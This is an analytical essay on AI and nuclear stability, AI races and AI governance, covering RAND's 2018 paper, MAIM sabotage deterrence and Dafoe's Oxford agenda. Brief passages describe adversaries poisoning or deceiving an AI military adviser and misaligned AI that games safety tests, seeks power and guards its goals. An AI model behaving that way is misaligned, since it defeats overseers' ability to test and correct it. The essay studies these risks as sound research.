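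Strategic stability exists when nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate or race to build arms. Geist and Lohn divided it into three parts. First-strike stability means that no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability means that leaders can get through a confrontation, such as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, without it escalating into war. Arms race stability means that neither side has a military advantage worth exploiting.

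A measure that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken another. Automatic retaliation would strongly deter a surprise attack, but in a crisis it could start a war over a false alarm. There are now nine nuclear states, which makes the problem harder. If the United States develops sensors to track a small nuclear power's launchers, Russia and China may fear for their own launchers.

### Finding hidden launchers

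To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, track it and hit it before it moves away. AI could help with the search by combining drone footage, satellite images and other signals faster than human analysts can. It helps less with the strike, because a launcher can drive off while the weapon is in flight.

Geist and Lohn drew on an unpublished RAND model of this problem. If a submarine-launched missile took ten minutes to arrive, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover the area a single launcher could have reached. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby would be enough. From very close range, even conventional weapons might work, and a threat to use those is much easier to believe.

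The attacker would therefore have to move forces close to the launchers and would have only minutes to strike. A country that saw such forces gathering might fire its missiles before it lost them. Geist and Lohn suggested verifiable agreements to keep these weapons at a distance. Governments have since done the opposite. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it collapsed in 2019, and in 2024 the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

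The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and its rival can find and destroy each one with a probability of 0.95. On average, five launchers survive. If the rival's failures are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the rival would need a probability of about 0.993 for each launcher.

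In practice, failures would often have a common cause, such as a type of decoy that fools every sensor. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the defender's decoys fail and the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.99, and a 10% chance that they work and the probability falls to 0.59. The overall probability is still 0.95, and five launchers still survive on average. But the attacker now has about a 33% chance of destroying every launcher, much higher than if failures were independent, and a 10% chance of a disastrous failure in which about 41 survive.

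The defender cannot see these probabilities, so a system that finds and destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.95 might look just like one with a probability of 0.999. Against the second system, the chance that no launcher survives is about 90% if failures are independent. A cautious government will plan for the more dangerous system. It may build more missiles, prepare to launch at the first warning or let field commanders fire without further orders, all of which increase the risk of an accidental war. A capability can therefore be destabilising even if others only believe that it works. Geist and Lohn thought that a capability that nearly worked might be even more dangerous than one that worked fully.

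Geist and Lohn take their main real example from Russia. In 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a slide describing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Russia was also returning to large missiles in silos, which it would probably have to launch while an attack was still under way. Geist and Lohn saw both as responses to American missile defences and precision weapons. The example is good evidence that states react to capabilities their rivals may never achieve, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which was only a small part of what Russia feared.

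The San Francisco workshop split over whether AI could find the launchers. A group of mostly nuclear experts thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in making AI produce convincing fakes, disagreed because they expected the defender could fool the system. If the defender is confident that it can, stability may return.

### Advice in a crisis

Geist and Lohn worried more about software that advises leaders on whether to escalate than about computers launching missiles, which they did not expect the United States to allow. AlphaGo had already astonished experts, and DeepMind was working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage supplies, build bases and fight with incomplete information. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of a military war game better than any human, and that commanders would then give its advice at least as much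 weight as their staff's. DeepMind's program reached the top rank of StarCraft players in 2019.

An AI's success in games could lead people to trust its nuclear advice too much, since there has never been a nuclear exchange to provide real data on how one unfolds. Simulations can fill part of the gap, and human advisers lack real data too. But an AI adviser would also have enemies who want it to fail. They could hack the computer or corrupt the data it learns from, perhaps by behaving in misleading ways for years. They could also move forces in a pattern they knew the software would classify as harmless. An enemy who believed such a trick would work might risk a first strike.

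People relying on the adviser might also misjudge it. Workshop participants agreed that the most dangerous time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, when users did not yet know its faults. Later, a machine that made fewer mistakes than people might make war less likely. Geist and Lohn cited the Soviet early warning system, which in September 1983 reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, but better software might not have produced it.

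One optimistic proposal was to give the enemy a copy of the software. Each side could then see what the other's adviser would recommend, which would make miscalculation less likely. But an enemy with a copy could also work out how far it could go without provoking a response, and could search the program for weaknesses. Geist and Lohn replied that if a program was too fragile to share, it was also too fragile to use, because an enemy might steal it anyway. Their argument supports testing the software as if it were public, but it only weakly supports publishing it, because a rival could learn from even a robust adviser how much aggression its owner would tolerate.

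### Possible futures and three camps

Workshop participants described four ways AI might develop. It might become superintelligent, make a sudden leap but remain worse than people at some things, improve steadily, or reach a plateau. Geist and Lohn treated the sudden leap and steady improvement together because both would produce powerful but fallible systems by 2040. They also sorted opinions into three camps. Complacents doubted that AI could do the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance, while Alarmists thought it could and wanted to keep it away from nuclear decisions. Subversionists concentrated on how an enemy might deceive or sabotage AI. The table below paraphrases theirs.

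| Camp | Progress stalls | AI is powerful but fallible | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | There is too little data, and the problems are too complex even for advanced AI | Unlikely to exist, but would probably be safer than humans |
| Alarmists | Unlikely | Software that barely works would alarm rivals and could fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity, deliberately or not |
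| Subversionists | Neutral | An enemy could make AI fail catastrophically, or the ability to do so could reassure a threatened state | Resistant to both subversion and human control |

AI in the 2020s belongs in the middle column. The Subversionists' concern has held up well. In 2025, for example, attackers deceived Claude. The Complacents had argued that only a machine generally more capable than people could judge a nuclear crisis better than they could. That argument was reassuring when general AI seemed remote, but less so once companies were selling general-purpose models.

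### Why Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside

Geist knew the argument for superintelligence well. He had written about Nick Bostrom's book in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2015, and The Kurzweil Library's *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015) summarised his article. Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve itself might become superintelligent within hours or minutes, and would then either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity, perhaps only as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

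Geist and Lohn concluded that nuclear policy would hardly matter if a superintelligence arrived, because a benevolent one would prevent nuclear war and a malevolent one would have many other ways to kill everyone. They added that most AI experts did not seem to consider superintelligence imminent or inevitable, but their argument is meant to show that nuclear planners could ignore it even if it were certain to arrive.

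The argument covers only the time after a superintelligence exists and omits the period when states believe that a rival is close to building one. Such a government might fear that it would soon be helpless and attack while it still could. Geist and Lohn had made the same point about missile launchers, where a rival's belief could be dangerous whether or not the technology worked. If they had applied this point to superintelligence, nuclear weapons would have mattered a great deal, because a threatened state might use them or threaten to. The Oxford research agenda, published later in 2018, listed preventive war among its catastrophic risks.

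Rivals would have time to act even against an AI that improved itself within minutes, contrary to what a defender of the paper might argue. Governments would see the recruitment, spending and data centres long beforehand, and could act on what they expected to happen. In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had tested a bomb.

Geist and Lohn also left out a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which might give one government enormous power over the others rather than save or destroy humanity. Allen and Chan had used this part of Bostrom's argument in their account of a self-reinforcing lead. Security analysts thus took different ideas from Bostrom's book, depending on whether they saw superintelligence mainly as a prize or as an uncontrollable force.

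### Superintelligence Strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) concentrated on the period that Geist and Lohn had skipped. They argued that states have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. Losing control of the system would endanger every country, while a rival that kept control might find ways to locate submarines and mobile launchers or to stop missiles in flight, and so escape retaliation.

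They also expected rivals to have some time to react. They imagined an AI that does research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. That is fast, but slow enough for a foreign intelligence service to notice.

Hendrycks and his two co-authors call their plan for deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A threatened state might begin by spying, then secretly sabotage the training of a rival's model. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, the data centre itself. To keep the conflict limited, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

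The analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on survivability, the feature that matters most. Nuclear deterrence is stable because the weapons can survive an attack, but MAIM requires AI projects that cannot. When a target is easy to destroy, rivals have a reason to attack early, which is what Geist and Lohn feared about mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues also want every state to know that its rivals are ready to commit sabotage, yet they praise methods that leave few traces. A state that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about the consequences of continuing.

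*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports deterrence in some circumstances, adds that sabotage could lead to military escalation and would probably delay advanced AI rather than stop it. If companies learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missile attacks would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the standoff would give states time to agree on slow, jointly supervised development, but do not claim that it could last indefinitely.

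### RAND's work on general AI and extinction in 2025

RAND returned to the neglected period in March 2025, when Mitre told the Senate that general AI posed five hard problems: sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. On instability, Mitre warned that states' beliefs about general AI could matter as much as the technology itself. Geist and Lohn had said nearly the same about AI and nuclear forces in 2018, though the testimony does not cite them.

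In September 2025, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that not even superintelligence would undo nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or choose its moves by tossing a coin. If the attacker's missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon cites North Korea as an example of how little a state needs, since it is tiny and poor but its nuclear weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion.

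If Fearon is right, Geist and Lohn were wrong to think that superintelligence would make nuclear policy trivial, because nuclear weapons would be one of the few things still protecting a country without advanced AI. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, including those of leaders and generals. It is hard to say how close persuasion could come to such control.

Fearon's argument is about what AI could do, so it is less reassuring about what leaders might believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that a leader who expects a rival to win the race may attack its laboratories or data centres even if the expected superweapon is impossible. Mueller also doubts that a threat to damage the attacker's AI industry in return would be enough to deter it. A state that is behind might gladly accept losses on both sides if its rival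 would lose more.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contributors disagree about whether the period should be short. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is uncertainty about what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed makes companies and countries neglect safety. States racing for a military advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress, which weakens Kreps's case.

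RAND also studied the possibility of extinction, which Geist and Lohn had accepted as one of only two outcomes. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, introduced it to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in May 2025. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found that AI could conceivably cause human extinction, but only with extreme difficulty. They considered nuclear war an unlikely cause and pandemics a greater threat. These findings offer limited comfort, because a nuclear war that killed billions of people but left some survivors would not count as extinction. The study also barely covers what governments might do to one another before anyone lost control of an AI.

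Other RAND researchers have tried to simulate that period. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advise a pretend National Security Advisor during a crisis over advanced AI. RAND now has a centre for the geopolitics of general AI, a subject its 2018 paper largely set aside.

### Geist's book and the paper's readers

The 2018 paper reached a wide audience through shorter versions. Lohn and Geist (2018) summarised it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*. RAND also produced a popular account built around Petrov's false alarm, which the World Economic Forum published as *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*. This account explained the danger of a false belief clearly, but after describing AlphaGo's unusual play, it referred to the military potential of "such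 superintelligence". AlphaGo was not a superintelligence, and Geist and Lohn had deliberately left superintelligence out of their analysis.

Geist's later book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), has drawn more visible attention from specialists. It argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if AI never made retaliatory forces vulnerable. In a review of the book, Lin (2025) gives two reasons why Geist doubts that more sensors will expose hidden weapons. The data may be false, and nothing in the data itself can reliably show which parts to ignore. Each new source of information also has to fit with all the others, so the amount of computation needed can grow faster than computers improve. Geist said in a radio interview about the book (KBIA 2023) that a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge.

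Lin points out that the argument about computation applies to the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough for a commander on a conventional battlefield. It is much less likely to be enough for a disarming nuclear strike, because even five surviving launchers could destroy several cities. The more practical obstacle is that the defender will adapt. It knows its own weapons better than the attacker does and can test decoys against them in advance.

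The book is closer to the Subversionists' view than the paper was. Geist now thinks AI's ability to deceive matters more than its ability to detect deception, and imagines "fog-of-war machines" that would confuse an enemy about what is happening. Hidden launchers might then be safer than before, but leaders would find it harder to tell what an opponent was doing in a crisis.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the book but not the 2018 paper. Fearon says he largely agrees with the book, and Horowitz (2026) cites it in an article that connects the paper's two main concerns. Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation than states that fear losing their launchers. These citations show that Geist's ideas remain in use, but they are evidence of the book's reach rather than the paper's. Lohn's later move to CSET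 and Jason Matheny's appointment as head of RAND may also have mattered.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is the policy that looks most like a result of the paper. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

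China partly accepted this position when Biden and Xi reached an agreement that November. The following month, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

None of these statements cites Geist and Lohn, and no public evidence shows that the paper influenced them. The idea was also much older than the paper. Geist and Lohn wrote that American and Soviet officials had never been keen to give launch decisions to computers, partly because they wanted to keep that power. Near the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if its leaders were dead or out of contact, but it reportedly chose one that passed the decision to officers in the field.

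The commitments also don't address most of the paper's concerns. They don't limit the use of AI to find another country's launchers. The American commitment of 2022 covers the information that reaches a president, so it could apply to an AI adviser. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision itself, so a leader could comply with it and still order a launch on the advice of an AI system that an enemy had manipulated.

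## Oxford's 2018 research agenda for AI governance

In August 2018, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, published *AI Governance*, a 53-page survey of questions about how the world should handle advanced AI. He made superintelligence a main reason for founding a new field of research, four months after Geist and Lohn had argued that nuclear planners could ignore it. Dafoe wrote the first draft in July 2017, when he taught at Yale, and finished it as head of a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had founded. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), he described governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, institutions and laws.

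The agenda contains almost no new findings. Dafoe wanted to show newcomers what they might work on, and warned them that the agenda could feel like a "firehose". In the preface he addressed scholars, policymakers and philanthropists "who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He concentrated on extreme risks partly because of this audience, and partly because people often have to prepare for such risks earlier and markets are less likely to deal with them. He added that these risks were not necessarily probable, or the most important ones. *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for machine-learning researchers, lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that anyone who studies a technology's risks must think them likely.

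### A middle threshold

Dafoe counted AI as transformative if it radically changed welfare, wealth or power. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had set a higher bar, requiring a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others had set a lower one, calling software transformative if it merely reorganised an industry.

Dafoe thought a broad definition would let researchers learn from the wider discussion of AI, most of which was not about revolutions, but might distract them from the largest effects. He chose a middle level partly because large changes can start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Even inventors misjudge their own work. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that men would not fly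 for fifty years.

The middle threshold suits security analysis because it includes narrow systems that could upset a military balance. But it is vague because Dafoe gave no measure of a radical change. Two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2026 and still disagree about whether it was transformative.

### The lab scenario and the three research clusters

The agenda opens with a hypothetical scenario set a year in the future. A leading lab concludes that a big push would probably give it new superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. These might include detecting lies, hacking, analysing intelligence, persuading people, doing science and perhaps improving AI itself. The lab does not know which abilities will come first, how they will interact or how hard they will be to make safe. Dafoe described the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes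 effects of advanced AI.

The scenario was early but now looks realistic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team working without AI. Months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI.

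Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a city. The technical landscape covers what is possible, like the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like the conflicting interests of developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is like the master plan they might agree on if they could cooperate. In an earlier version, presented at Stanford's security centre, the third part covered the available options for global governance (CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* has the outline). By 2018 he was asking what people would ideally want, and he admitted this cluster was the least developed.

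In the technical cluster, Dafoe listed ways that progress might suddenly become fast and broad. One was an "overhang", a stock of some useful input that developers suddenly learn to exploit. His examples included digitised science textbooks and the internet. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of online text, fit this description well.

Dafoe was less sure whether narrow or general systems would come first. In 2018 AI still failed at Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. He thought many kinds of transformative AI might arrive long before such common sense, though he noted that many thinkers found the opposite plausible. Within about two years, language models were solving most of these puzzles, while reliable lie detection remained out of reach.

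### Four catastrophic risks

**Robust totalitarianism.** A dictator normally depends on soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons could remove this check. AI could also combine data on people's searches, emails, faces and movements to identify opponents before they organised, and could spread persuasive propaganda cheaply. Democracies would be vulnerable too if power shifted from the public to a small elite. Dafoe noted that surveillance could also be used for good, such as checking whether countries were keeping an AI agreement, and that encryption might allow such checks without exposing everyone's private data.

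Dafoe, citing Geist and Lohn, described how AI could lead to great-power war. A state might start a preventive war because it feared a rival's growing power, or machines might escalate a crisis into war faster than people could manage. He also distinguished "systemic" risks from accidents. If AI exposed one country's missiles before the nuclear powers had adapted their strategies and agreements, war could become more likely even if every system worked as designed, so better testing would not help.

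**Misaligned superhuman AI.** Dafoe distinguished accidents in which a system is "too dumb" from those in which it is "too clever". A program meant to race boats learned to collect rewards by driving in circles. Researchers who tried to evolve an oscillating circuit got one that picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead. A much more capable system might pursue the wrong goal and cause human extinction. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to gain power and keep its goal unchanged, and it might recognise safety tests and game them. Dafoe compared this to Volkswagen deceiving regulators about emissions, even though the company employed many people with common sense. Racing to develop AI increases the danger because safety work takes time and money.

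**Competition can erode values** without any single disaster, because competitors repeatedly have to choose between what they care about and what keeps them powerful. Suppose one company has people make its important decisions, while a rival leaves its own to faster machines. If the rival wins customers, the first company must copy it or shrink. The whole industry could end up in a situation that none of its members wanted.

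Dafoe saw all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, including people in other countries and later generations. He argued that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. His section on safety gives reasons to doubt this. It lists estimates of the cost of making advanced AI safe that range from 1% of the cost of developing the system to more than 100%, and ends with "We don't know". If the pessimists are right, good institutions would be sufficient only if they were strong enough to stop a project.

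### The expert survey

In the introduction, Dafoe wrote that AI experts saw about a 10% chance that AI would radically transform welfare, wealth or power within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two decades. The figures come from a survey he helped run in 2016, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey covered "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast was a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

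This is a much stricter standard than transformative AI, because an AI could upset the nuclear balance without being better than every human at plumbing. The experts' answers therefore implied a higher chance of transformative AI than Dafoe reported. He gave the stricter definition in a footnote, but readers of the main text could easily miss the difference.

In the footnote, Dafoe also attributes the figures to the median respondent, but they don't match the raw answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Some respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach 10%, and their median answer was 15 years away. Others had to give the chance for particular years, and their median answers were 1% after ten years and 10% after twenty. Dafoe's figures are closer to the averaged forecast, in which a minority who expected AI soon can greatly raise the early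 probabilities.

Other differences in wording mattered even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task in 45 years, but every occupation only in 122, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

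Dafoe warned that the forecasts were not especially reliable. Nobody had checked whether events these researchers called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and the researchers were not experts on forecasting or on the overall course of AI. But he thought more careful methods gave a similar timeline. He was less careful in reporting their expectations for superhuman AI, writing that most thought it very likely to be beneficial. The median respondent gave only a 25% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of an extremely good one. The median probabilities were 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

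The nine years ended in 2025 without machines that could do everything, but that is little evidence about whether a 10% forecast was sound. The survey's narrower questions are a better test. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest, in about 34 years, and to prove publishable theorems routinely in about 43. AI reached the Putnam level in 2025. By 2026 it was proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades, though people often still chose the problems. The respondents were too optimistic about robots. They expected one to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but robots were still far slower then.

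Expert opinion moved little at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a repeat survey conducted in 2019, found that experts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, to 2047, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now point to general AI in the 2030s, and some heads of leading labs expect it within one to four years.

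Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts still underestimated AI progress in the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worse, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Not everyone expects a sudden leap. In the spring 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. But if the markets are even roughly right, a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2038 was much too low.

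### The international security chapter

Dafoe described near-term problems such as autonomous weapons, AI-assisted hacking and political influence campaigns as "lite" versions of what might follow. Governments that handled them well would set useful precedents while the stakes were lower.

Dafoe then asked when a state might take control of AI research. In 2018 researchers published most basic work openly, but he expected that this could change if governments began to see AI as a critical military or economic asset. He suggested that leading developers should perhaps keep their methods from spreading, since a close race might be more dangerous than one with a clear leader. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust or verify an agreement, because they cannot see each other's work. Since then, companies themselves have stopped publishing much of their research, often for commercial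 reasons, and the United States has restricted chip exports instead of taking over the labs.

According to Dafoe, competitors in a technology race gain so much from being ahead that they have a reason to sacrifice safety, openness and even democracy for speed. Leaders may not be able to prevent such a race. In 1957, American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress in space, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the Sputnik satellite was unimportant. But within months, public alarm had redirected American technology policy and led to the creation of the agency that became DARPA.

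Dafoe thought countries could avoid or end a race through norms, agreements, treaties or institutions. He suggested six conditions that would help, and thought AI was unlikely to meet four of them. States would have trouble agreeing on what counted as compliance and checking it, would risk a lot if a rival cheated, and would be tempted to cheat themselves. He was more hopeful about the other two. Governments might recognise a common interest in avoiding extinction, and he thought China and the West had a "relatively cooperative relationship" compared with the parties to other arms races, though this is less true now.

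He also described four kinds of international body:

- An agency that sets safety standards.
- One that also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations.
- One strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
- One that develops the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it, like the authority in the Baruch Plan.

Dafoe called the first "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". Governments have so far mostly preferred national institutes, summits and voluntary commitments.

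The chapter ends with the more alarming possibility that one or several racers might "stabilize" the world on their own. Dafoe refers to the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon". He does not recommend this route, which could provoke the preventive war he fears.

### The model behind the race argument

To support the claim that racing makes disaster more likely, Dafoe cited a formal model by three researchers connected with Bostrom's institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assumed the following:

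- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds.

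*e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

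If two teams, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and each has reason to keep cutting safety until both reach 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. Both would have been better off staying safe, but neither could achieve this alone.

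The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leader then needs only enough speed to discourage the team in second place. If the leader chooses safety level *s* and has a capability advantage of Δ, the second team would have to lower its safety to *s* − Δ to win, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with an advantage of 0.2 chooses only 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

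The model's formulas give these overall chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Competition therefore does not always reduce safety. Two teams that are only moderately hostile may take every precaution, as long as they do not know who is ahead. Adding teams usually reduces safety, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. A larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to win without taking risks.

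Dafoe treated the model as open to question. He asked whether close races are more dangerous in general, and cited an economic model in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

### Objections to race models and race language

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed in their 2013 model that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that ignores safety, which gives a company a reason for caution that the 2013 model leaves out. The race in the 2019 model also takes many steps, so whether a developer benefits from ignoring safety depends partly on how long the race lasts. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft from Dafoe's former centre, considers two states and varies their technical knowledge, their enmity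 and how much performance they lose by being safe.

A deeper criticism is that the model assumes the competitors want to win, so it cannot show that racing is wise. *Against racing to AGI* defines a racer as someone whose decisions about AI development aim mainly at reaching AGI first, and argues against racing even if one accepts much of its supporters' view of the world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

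*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, competitors race however large the potential catastrophe is. A state that holds back gains no protection if its rival's AI can destroy both, so it may as well try to win. The disagreement depends largely on what the rival would do. Holding back could save both countries if the rival would stop too, but it might achieve little if the rival would continue regardless. Countries therefore need ways to check on one another. Dafoe doubted that compliance with an agreement would be easy to verify but thought creative technical solutions might help.

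Critics also object to the word "race". Dafoe cited a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the harm that this framing can do. If officials keep hearing that they are in a race, they may cut corners and alarm their rivals, who then start racing too. Three researchers in Dafoe's circle, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, warned against zero-sum thinking about America and China in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. A fair defence of the agenda is that avoiding the word does not remove the incentives to race, and that nobody can prevent a race without studying how races work. The agenda also has a whole section on ways out of a race. But Dafoe also asked how those in the lead could keep their advantage, and that passage is as open to selective reading as Allen and Chan's scenario of a self-reinforcing lead.

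The 2013 model has stayed in use longer than most writing on AI from its time. Two 2026 papers on catastrophic AI races, *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite it.

### Superintelligence and security studies

Of the five studies, only Dafoe's makes superintelligence central. In his first sentence, he says that AI will probably become superhuman at most important tasks this century, and he recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an overview. He thought that superintelligence would change the world more profoundly than the agricultural or industrial revolution had. The researchers in the 2016 survey were less sure that it would come quickly. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts reported a 50% chance within thirty years.

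Three of the four catastrophes Dafoe described could result from AI systems less capable than superintelligence, so a sceptic about superintelligence would still have reason to read most of the agenda.

The agenda is less clearly a security study. About seven of its 53 pages cover international security, and it also covers jobs, inequality, public opinion and moral philosophy. Dafoe did not assess any country's forces, work through a historical case in detail or advise a defence ministry, and the agenda poses questions rather than recommending what a military should buy or ban.

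Dafoe nevertheless put security close to the centre of the agenda. He wrote that it might be the most important part of AI politics, and that military considerations would probably dominate economic ones once AI offered a strategic advantage. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, he had called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". He spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in 2018, and Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018) lists his presentation of the agenda to the university's international relations scholars that October. He also drew selectively on security experts, citing JASON's report for its criticism of AI's reliability without mentioning its scorn for warnings about extinction.

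The agenda is a plan for research in social science and philosophy, including security research that few people had begun at the time.

### The centre before and after Oxford

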